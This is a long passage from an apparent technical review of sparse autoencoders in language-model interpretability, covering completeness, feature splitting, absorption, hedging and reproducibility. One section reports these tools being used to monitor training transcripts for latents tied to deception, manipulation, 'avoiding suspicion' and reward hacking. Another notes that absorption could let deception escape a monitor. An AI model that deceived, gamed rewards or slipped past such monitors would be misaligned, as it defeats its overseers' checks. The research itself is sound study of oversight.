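Bricken and colleagues were least confident about completeness. They replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the layer's contribution to prediction survived:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when those activations are set to zero. The dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and the largest, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%.

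Gao and colleagues later criticised this kind of scale as too generous, and Bricken and colleagues already regarded their own percentages as overestimates. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high figures by training a new transformer with a much smaller MLP. They also expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point would take more latents than the one before. Some of the latents behind the 79% have no clear label, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the layer people understand.

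### The parallel study on Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues independently worked on the same idea in models with several layers. They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M and compared the latents with units from other methods, using the automated labels described earlier. The latents scored higher than single axes, random directions, principal components, and the directions found by independent component analysis, which looks for those along which the data are least like a bell curve. The advantage was large in the early layers and almost gone in the last one. That may be because latents in late layers are easier to understand from their effect on the output, which the labelling model wasn't shown.

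They also tested whether the latents pick out what the model uses for a particular task. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied the values of a few latents from that run into the original one. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components to bring the output equally close to that of the "Vanessa" run. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to be responsible.

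The autoencoders' reconstructions lost a lot of information. Substituting them for the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which means the model became about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues reported that reconstruction got worse smoothly as they strengthened the sparsity penalty, with no bend in the curve. If every activation were a sum of a certain number of features, one might expect the error to fall quickly as the dictionary used more latents at once, then level off when it reached that number. They took the smooth curve as some evidence against a single correct decomposition into features, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments. The evidence is weak, because the number of features present might also vary so much from token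 to token that any bend would blur.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024 researchers applied the method to commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

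The best-known latent found by Templeton and colleagues responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When they held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Other latents in these dictionaries are much more abstract than "Arabic script", which a program can recognise from the characters alone. One responds to mistakes in computer code, such as division by zero or a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers held this latent high, the model output an error report for code that had no error. When they held it strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the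 fault. Another latent responds to functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers activated it on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3, with the explanation that the function returns a sum.

These experiments partly address the worry about one-layer models, because the latents have effects that fit their concepts even when half of a large network comes after them. As in the smaller model, few latents matched a neuron. In a random sample, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. But Templeton and colleagues also chose most of their examples by hand, and they found it easier to measure whether a concept is present when its latent is active than whether the latent is active every time the concept appears.

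The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. A concept was more likely to have its own latent if it appeared often in the text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, and the other 65% or so were dead. They thought the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training the model had. However, the reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify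 New York City.

Gao and colleagues largely solved the problem of dead latents. Only 7% were dead in their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They started each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to model whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries grew, but the best-fitting curves levelled off above zero. This suggests that activations contain something, perhaps noise or another sort of structure, that a larger dictionary of the same kind would never capture.

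"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also measured how focused the latents' effects are. In GPT-2 small, ablating one latent changed the scores of the equivalent of 10% to 14% of possible tokens, compared with 60% for ablating one axis of the residual stream. But many randomly chosen examples of active latents, especially in GPT-4, didn't fit a single meaning well enough. The researchers hoped better techniques and larger dictionaries would fix this.

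### Use in safety testing

By 2026, Anthropic was using sparse autoencoders to examine its own new models. Its February safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 included them among the company's "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic used them again on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model when its *System Card* (2026) appeared in April. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside summary of the card, the company trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that identified latents for deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the scores used in training), then monitored them by regularly sampling transcripts from the model's later training.

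A partial list of features is enough for this kind of monitoring. A latent for deception is useful if it flags transcripts that people should read, although transcripts it doesn't flag may still contain deception.

People also still have to work out what the latents mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a newer tool that turns activations directly into text. It said that Anthropic had learned a great deal from earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders, but that they "don't speak for themselves".

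## Whether a dictionary is complete and its features indivisible

If Bricken and colleagues' conjecture is right, a dictionary should get closer to the model's true features as it grows. In their dictionary of 512 latents, one latent was active on all base64 text. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents divided that text among them, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more latents for it.

Of the three, one responds more to letters and another to digits. This distinction helps with prediction because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token. Another digit therefore can't follow a single-digit token, and the digit latent gives digits much lower scores as the next token. The remaining latent was harder to explain. It responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, and its other top examples also contain stretches that decode to ordinary text. The researchers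 hadn't expected the model to distinguish kinds of base64, and the single broad latent had obscured the distinction.

Feature splitting also explains some latents in the small dictionary that looked like mistakes. One was active on every word that starts with the token "P". This seemed wrong because the model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using its MLP. In larger dictionaries, many latents respond to "P", each in its own context and with its own effect on the output. The broad latent apparently combined these narrower ones.

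The hundred or so latents for "the" are more puzzling. Bricken and colleagues distinguish a local code, which has a separate unit for each word in each context, from a compositional code, which has one unit for the word and another for the context. A local code makes sense for "die", which is an article in German and a verb or a noun in English. It is less obvious why a model would need separate units for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics.

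The narrow latents predict different words. The latent for "the" in general mathematical prose favours "denominator" and "theorem", a narrower one for machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier", and one for field theory favours "Lagrangian". But a latent for "the" and a separate latent for field theory could together also favour "Lagrangian". The sparsity penalty favours joint latents in either case, so inspecting the latents can't show whether the model itself represents the word and the topic jointly or separately.

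### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. They trained eight on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two existing ones for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In a procedure they call stitching, they add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and check the reconstruction error. They call the latent novel if the error falls, because it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because it duplicates something already there.

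In the coloured-shapes example, adding a duplicate latent makes reconstruction worse. The dictionary with six latents reconstructs a blue square exactly, as blue plus square. If we add the "blue square" latent from the dictionary with nine, all three latents are active, the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be, and the squared error rises from 0 to 2. Removing "blue" and "square" would fix this reconstruction but ruin those of blue circles and red squares. The only swap that avoids this damage is to replace all six simple latents with all nine joint ones, which returns the error to 0 and lowers L0 from 2 to 1.

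Testing every combination of latents would take too much computing power, so Leask and colleagues sort them by angle. A latent in the larger dictionary counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller one is below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They link each of the others, called reconstruction latents, to the latents it resembles and swap whole linked groups.

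This rule is approximate. "Blue square" has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with both "blue" and "square", so it just qualifies as a reconstruction latent and links to both. "Large blue square" would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each of its three parts, so it would count as novel under the GPT-2 rule even though it adds nothing new to them.

The change in error is better evidence. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding these to the smallest dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%, which compounds of existing latents could not have done. One of the added latents responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent is active, the error rises by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 in the larger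 one. Chance differences between training runs probably explain little of the difference between the two dictionaries, because when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a close match.

Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the largest one in the study probably is too. Going from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still lowered the squared error from 1.21 to 1.14, with about the same number of latents active on each token.

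### The part that dictionaries fail to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues had found that the error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what remains, using existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the reconstruction error from the activation, which divides every activation into three parts (leaving out constant offsets):

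$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + n$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, $Bx$ is the linear error, and $n$ is the nonlinear error, which the linear map can't predict. If the model stores a feature as a direction but the dictionary has no latent for it, a linear map can often still recover it, so missing features of this kind should show up mostly in the linear error.

The linear map accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. It accounted for less in larger dictionaries, as expected if those dictionaries had learned some of the missing features. The nonlinear error, by contrast, stayed about the same in the middle layers as dictionary size increased with L0 fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat, though this finding is based on few dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

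Engels and colleagues took one dictionary of about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and trained a new autoencoder on each of its two kinds of error, linear and nonlinear, to see what they contain. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated labelling. These gaps suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that the dictionary missed, but they are small.

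Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. When the researchers kept the feature directions fixed and used a stronger algorithm to choose the strengths, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so it doesn't come mainly from a weak encoder. If the trend in the middle layers continues, a larger dictionary of the same kind will capture more rare features but still leave out the nonlinear part.

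### Taking a latent apart

Some latents in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries closely matched several latents in a smaller one. Ordinary splitting would produce the opposite pattern, with one broad latent matching several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger dictionaries contained compound latents. They tested this with a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's decoder directions instead of on activations. Its units are called meta-latents.

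They gave it the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and allowed it 2,304 meta-latents. On average it used about four for each direction, and it reproduced 55% of the variation. Some of the results are easy to read:

| Latent | Meta-latents that make it up |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | science; fame; outer space; Germany; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | sport; an initial R; Ireland; leagues |
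| Android | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such a dictionary made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

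The coloured shapes suggest why larger dictionaries would contain more compounds. If the shapes also come in three sizes, a dictionary can describe them with 9 simple latents, three of which are active at once, or with 27 joint latents, only one of which is active at once. Only a large dictionary has room for the 27, and the sparsity penalty favours them because fewer latents are active. Enlarging a dictionary would then move it further from indivisible units, contrary to what Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

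But the Einstein result doesn't show that the model has no unit for Einstein. Bricken and colleagues point out that latents with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. "Einstein" and "scientist" make many of the same words more likely, so their directions could overlap even if the model has a single unit for Einstein. Parts of the table fit this reading. Neither Ireland nor the letter R is part of the concept of rugby, so some meta-latents seem to reflect association or spelling.

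Geometry alone can't show whether a model builds its features from simpler units. In the dictionary of nine, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A model that adds up six simple units would produce those nine directions, but a model with nine units of its own would produce them too if all blue things had similar consequences and all squares did as well. A meta-autoencoder could find the same six parts in both models.

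The difference would show in what the model does with the activation. In a one-layer model, a direction that is exactly "the" plus "physics" can't produce the sharper predictions that Bricken and colleagues had in mind, because those require something that neither part supplies. The 45% of variation that the meta-latents don't reproduce could therefore be noise, or it could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. In a deeper model, a later layer could also respond to the combination in a way that it doesn't respond to either part alone.

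Leask and colleagues showed that many latents have interpretable parts, which is enough to count against canonical units as they define them. Determining whether the model or the sparsity penalty combined those parts requires an independent measure of what the model represents.

### Latents with holes in them

First letters provide such a measure because they are easy to check. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use labelled examples, to identify the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for latents that also identified the letter.

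In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although a probe could detect the S there and the model could spell the word. A different latent, for variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

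Ablating the "short" latent hurt the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The latent for the word had taken over the information about the letter, which they call feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty explains absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. If each has its own latent, both latents are active on "short". If the "short" latent's direction is instead the sum of the two, that latent alone can reconstruct "short", provided that the S latent stays off. Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct everything exactly, but the L1 penalty is lower with absorption, as it was with "blue square". Absorption works because "short" always starts with S. In a simulation with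 four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two latents.

The compound here is hard to attribute to the model, because a single probe direction picks out S-words including "short", and the S component of the "short" latent has the effect we would expect from the probe. Absorption is also worse than ordinary splitting, because a reader can't tell from the S latent that "short" is missing. The same study found ordinary splitting in another dictionary, which had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". That split does no harm because the two latents together cover the concept in an obvious way.

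Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider or sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly replaces them. *SAEBench* notes that the broad latent often stays weakly active while other latents make up the difference. Spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because a given word always starts with the same letter. The result still matters for monitoring, because a latent for deception could fail to activate on a form of deception that has its own latent.

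### Latents that mix in their neighbours

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different distortion. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, start with an autoencoder that has one latent to describe two perpendicular features. Feature 1 is present in 25% of activations. Feature 2 is present in a fifth of those activations and in no others. Ideally the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

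A short calculation shows why it doesn't. Let the latent's direction lie at an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 2, and let both features have strength 1. With no sparsity penalty, the average squared error is

$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term comes from the 20% of activations with feature 1 alone and the second from the 5% with both. The error is 0.050 at $\theta = 0$, where the latent is correct, and reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees. The latent then contains about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. The researchers call this mixing "hedging" and found a mixture close to this one in the autoencoder they trained.

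If two features are negatively correlated, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing one. A stronger sparsity penalty fixes neither case, because the mixture doesn't make the latent active more often. The latent doesn't mix in the missing feature if the two features occur independently, or if their correlation is positive but weak and the sparsity penalty is strong enough. But in real text, nearly every feature is probably correlated with some others.

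To detect hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B, added one more latent, and continued training. As a control, they continued training the original dictionary for the same length of time without the addition. The new latent came to respond to stylesheet (CSS) files in web pages. Of the existing latents, the one that lost the most along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link to stylesheets. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently also represented part of the stylesheet feature. Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in the small ones but occurred in all of them.

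So no dictionary width avoids both problems. Hedging also weakens the case for treating a small dictionary's latents as indivisible units that larger dictionaries combine. Its "scientist" latent, for example, may include a little of other features that tend to occur with the scientist feature.

### Building a hierarchy into the dictionary

One reply to these findings is that they expose a poor training objective and say little about whether the model has features. A better objective might recover them. Matryoshka autoencoders try to do this by adding up a loss for each of several nested groups of latents:

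$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" is in an early group and "short" is in a later one, the early group has to reconstruct "short" without the later latent. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the early group's reconstruction error rises, so training favors absorption less.

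The early groups are in effect very small dictionaries, though, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues therefore weighted the groups differently. When a narrow feature implies a broad one, absorption gives the broad latent's encoder a negative amount of the narrow feature and hedging gives it a positive amount, so the two can cancel. In a simulation with one broad feature and three narrow ones, giving the inner group a quarter of the outer group's weight recovered almost exactly the right latents.

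On Gemma 2 2B, they divided 32,768 latents into five nested groups. Giving each group about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores compared with both equal weights and an ordinary autoencoder. But they show that a single weight can't always balance every pair of features, because the amount of hedging depends on how often the two features occur together, which varies from pair to pair.

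*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy directly into the autoencoder. Each narrow latent has a broader parent latent and can be active only when its parent is. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, this design did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption, splitting and compounds, and it reconstructed activations better. Its drawback is a large number of dead latents.

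They also found a flaw in the usual way of identifying parents and children, which is to check whether the broad latent is active whenever the narrow one is. By that test, a latent for political parties was a child of a latent for times such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent was faintly active on words like "Republican". Another latent was active on 20% of tokens, had no readable meaning, and counted as a parent of most latents that had one. Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction $d_c^*$ of the child's concept and compute

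$$\min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. The score is high only if both point towards the concept, and it was much lower for the political parties than for the time latent's other children.

These designs show that absorption isn't inevitable, but they are weak evidence that the model itself has a hierarchy. A tree-structured autoencoder returns a tree whatever it is trained on, just as an ordinary one returns directions. A tree also allows each child only one parent, but "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing through dictionaries of increasing size and found a pattern "more complex than a tree", in which latents merged as well as split.

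They still favour the view that splitting is mostly a change of resolution. The base64 and "P" latents fit this view well, and merging is compatible with it. The latent for "make sure" fits less well, because the smaller dictionary had no broader version of it to split. Absorption is a more serious problem, because the broad latents that survive in a large dictionary should still cover their concepts, but they develop arbitrary gaps that become more common as the dictionary grows.

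### Pairings of words and roles

The dispute so far has assumed that if a latent has parts, it is their sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, question that assumption. A plain sum of "actor", "chef" and "see" would be the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". The model has to record which word plays which part. In an older scheme called the tensor product representation, which they adopt, each word is a filler with a vector $f$, each position in the sentence is a role with a vector $r$, and the sentence is a sum of products:

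$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. A linear map then turns the total into a vector in the model's activation space.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to the activations of six models on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for over 90% of the variation in three models designed to represent whole sentences, and for over 60% in three language models, including Qwen3-8B. They then built an autoencoder directly from the fitted formula, without training, and gave it one latent for each pairing of a word and a role. The sentences used 77 occupations, each as either subject or object, and 5 verbs, which makes 159 pairings.

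The constructed autoencoders explained 96% of the variance on average. In five of the six models they explained slightly less than ordinary TopK autoencoders, but their latents matched the intended pairings better in all six. In ModernBERT, for example, 99.8% of the time a constructed latent was more active when its pairing was present than when it was absent, compared with 72.5% for the TopK autoencoder. The researchers also used the formula to calculate how a language model's activations should change if the sentence had a different subject. Making that change had almost the same effect on the output as copying the activations from a sentence with the other subject.

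On this account, "actor as subject" is a genuine part of how the model represents the sentence, and it also has an internal structure that it shares with "actor as object". A meta-autoencoder could easily miss what they share. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity of two pairings, before the final linear map, is the product of the similarities of their parts:

$$(f \otimes r) \cdot (f' \otimes r') = (f \cdot f')\,(r \cdot r')$$

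If the subject and object roles are perpendicular, the two "actor" latents are also perpendicular, even though they represent the same word. A method that only breaks latents into sums of directions would find no part that the two share. So failing to break a latent into a sum doesn't prove that it is indivisible.

The same scheme could describe the many latents for "the", with the word as the filler and the subject matter as the role. The model would then bind "the" to "physics", rather than simply adding the two or using a hundred unrelated units. However, Zhang and McCoy's evidence comes from sentences with one fixed structure, and they specified the roles by hand. In ordinary text, a researcher would first have to find out which roles the model uses.

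## Whether retraining finds the same features

If a model's activations have only one good sparse description, autoencoders that start from different random weights should all learn the same latents. Before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, mathematicians had worked out conditions under which such a description is unique. These conditions are strict, and real activations probably don't meet all of them.

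### When a sparse description is unique

Suppose we already know the dictionary and need only the strength of each direction in an activation. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that if a description of an activation uses fewer directions than half the spark, every other description of that activation uses more directions. Subtracting one description from another gives a weighted sum equal to zero, so together the two must use at least as many directions as the spark.

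In the background section's triangle, no two directions cancel but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. The theorem therefore guarantees uniqueness only when one feature is active. With two active, uniqueness can fail, because A and B at strength 1 give the same activation as C at strength −1. A ReLU autoencoder avoids this particular ambiguity because its strengths can't be negative, but the theorem allows both signs.

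Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, because it means checking a vast number of combinations. The coherence $\mu$, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, is much easier to compute. *Fast and Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Representation Recovery Using Generalized SL0* (2018) gives the bound $\text{spark} \ge 1 + 1/\mu$, so a description with $k$ active latents is certainly unique if

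$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

This guarantee doesn't apply to real dictionaries. For 64 active latents, $\mu$ would have to be below $1/127$, or about 0.008. But 16,384 directions can't all be that close to perpendicular in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. By the Welch bound, a standard result, at least one pair has an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active latents.

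The coherence bound allows for the worst case, though. If the 16,384 directions were random, any 768 of them would almost certainly be independent, and every description with up to 384 latents would be unique. The trouble is that the spark only rules out two descriptions of *exactly* the same activation. An autoencoder always leaves some error, so descriptions that nearly agree also compete. To rule those out, any small group of directions has to be close to perpendicular as a group. This condition is known as restricted isometry:

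$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

Here $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, $z$ is any list of strengths with few non-zero entries, and $\delta$ should be small.

An autoencoder has to learn the dictionary too. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that this problem can still have a single answer, apart from the order and scale of the directions, if the dictionary meets a spark condition and the data contain enough different combinations. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ well-chosen examples are enough for $m$ directions with $k$ active at once.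 For 64 active latents out of 16,384, that is about $10^{363}$ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a simulation with 16 features, three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but a TopK autoencoder trained on 50,000 recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt the theory to autoencoders. They prove that two runs will nearly agree if both reconstruct well, restricted isometry roughly holds for the combinations of latents that occur, and those combinations are varied enough. One requirement is that, for every latent, some pair of tokens shares that latent and no other. The absorption example from the last section violates this requirement, because any two tokens that share "short" also share "starts with S".

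Reconstruction error and the training process are also obstacles to finding the same features. Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local minima, so two runs can reach different solutions even if one is best.

### The triangle, rotated

If a second dictionary has the triangle's three directions rotated by 60 degrees, they lie at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each new direction is 60 degrees from two of the old ones and opposite to the third, so its highest cosine similarity with any of them is 0.5. Researchers usually require at least 0.7 to count a latent as found again, so none of the three original latents would count.

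Yet both dictionaries describe the same plane. If the activations cover the plane evenly, both reconstruct them equally well with the same number of active latents, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

The two dictionaries no longer tie if A, B and C are features that occur one at a time. The original dictionary then needs only one latent at strength 1, whereas the rotated one needs two, each at strength 1, because A is the sum of the directions at 60 and 300 degrees. The L1 penalty is twice as high for the rotated dictionary, so training with that penalty should find the original. Training a TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ doesn't favor either dictionary, since both can reconstruct every activation perfectly.

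The score also depends on how the measure treats sign. Song and colleagues take the absolute value of the cosine, so opposite directions count as the same. By their measure, the rotated dictionary matches the original perfectly, and no rotation of the triangle could lower a best match below 0.87.

### Two runs on Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. Latents have no fixed order, so they matched them across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were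 at least 0.7.

By this rule the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. The similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low, so most of the unshared latents had no close match in the other run.

The latents without a close match, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had somewhat worse labels on average, but many were still readable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was matched with in the other run, at a similarity of 0.10, responds to short groups of characters inside longer words.

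In a comparison of nine training runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If each run picked a different part of one long list of features, the share of latents unique to a single run should approach zero as more runs are compared. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero, which is some evidence against a single list, though nine runs are too few to establish where the curve ends.

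On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries from different training runs agreed less as they added latents, contrary to the realist's expectation. Agreement also fell when they let more latents be active at once, and rose with longer training.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which latents reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call this share the latent's reappearance probability.

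The average was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. Roughly half were what the researchers call stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. Roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The labels of stable and unstable latents differ so much that GPT-5, shown only the labels, sorted 88 out of 100 correctly. Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling, such as words containing "cran" or names starting with "Mc". Stable ones more often respond to a phrase like "so as to" or to a grammatical role. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

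Unstable latents also matter less to the model's predictions. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and made next-token prediction only slightly worse. Removing the stable latents did much more damage.

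They then looked at how the two groups fill the space, using a measure called effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The $p_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, scaled to add up to 1. If the directions spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular dimensions, the effective rank is $n$. In equal-sized samples, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions for unstable latents and 80% to 81% for stable ones.

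The unstable latents occupy the same region from run to run, even though the latents themselves don't recur. The leading dimensions of the unstable latents in one run captured the unstable latents of another run almost as well as the other run's own leading dimensions did. Similarly, the rotated triangle stays in the same plane although all its directions change.

But these regions are much bigger than a plane. A subspace that fills 59% of the dimensions holds, on average, 59% of the squared length of any random direction, so two runs would overlap heavily by chance. Agreement among the first few dimensions is stronger evidence that the runs found the same structure. The result shows that unstable latents consistently concentrate in part of the space, but not that this part divides into small planes with one concept each.

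To check whether crowding alone can produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run. The twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the runs agreed on the plane far better than chance. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. Instability should also appear wherever a model stores a concept as a curve or surface, as a later section explains.

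### Why one study reports 30% and the other 75%

Both headline figures estimate the share of one dictionary's latents that also appear in another, so the gap between them needs explaining. The choice between one-to-one matching and a simple search for the nearest latent doesn't explain it, because each team tried both and found little difference.

The condition on the encoder probably matters more. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder directions to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder directions. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report results under both kinds of rule for the same autoencoders, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a match when only the decoder was compared, but under 2% passed the stricter rule, which includes the encoder, across three seeds.

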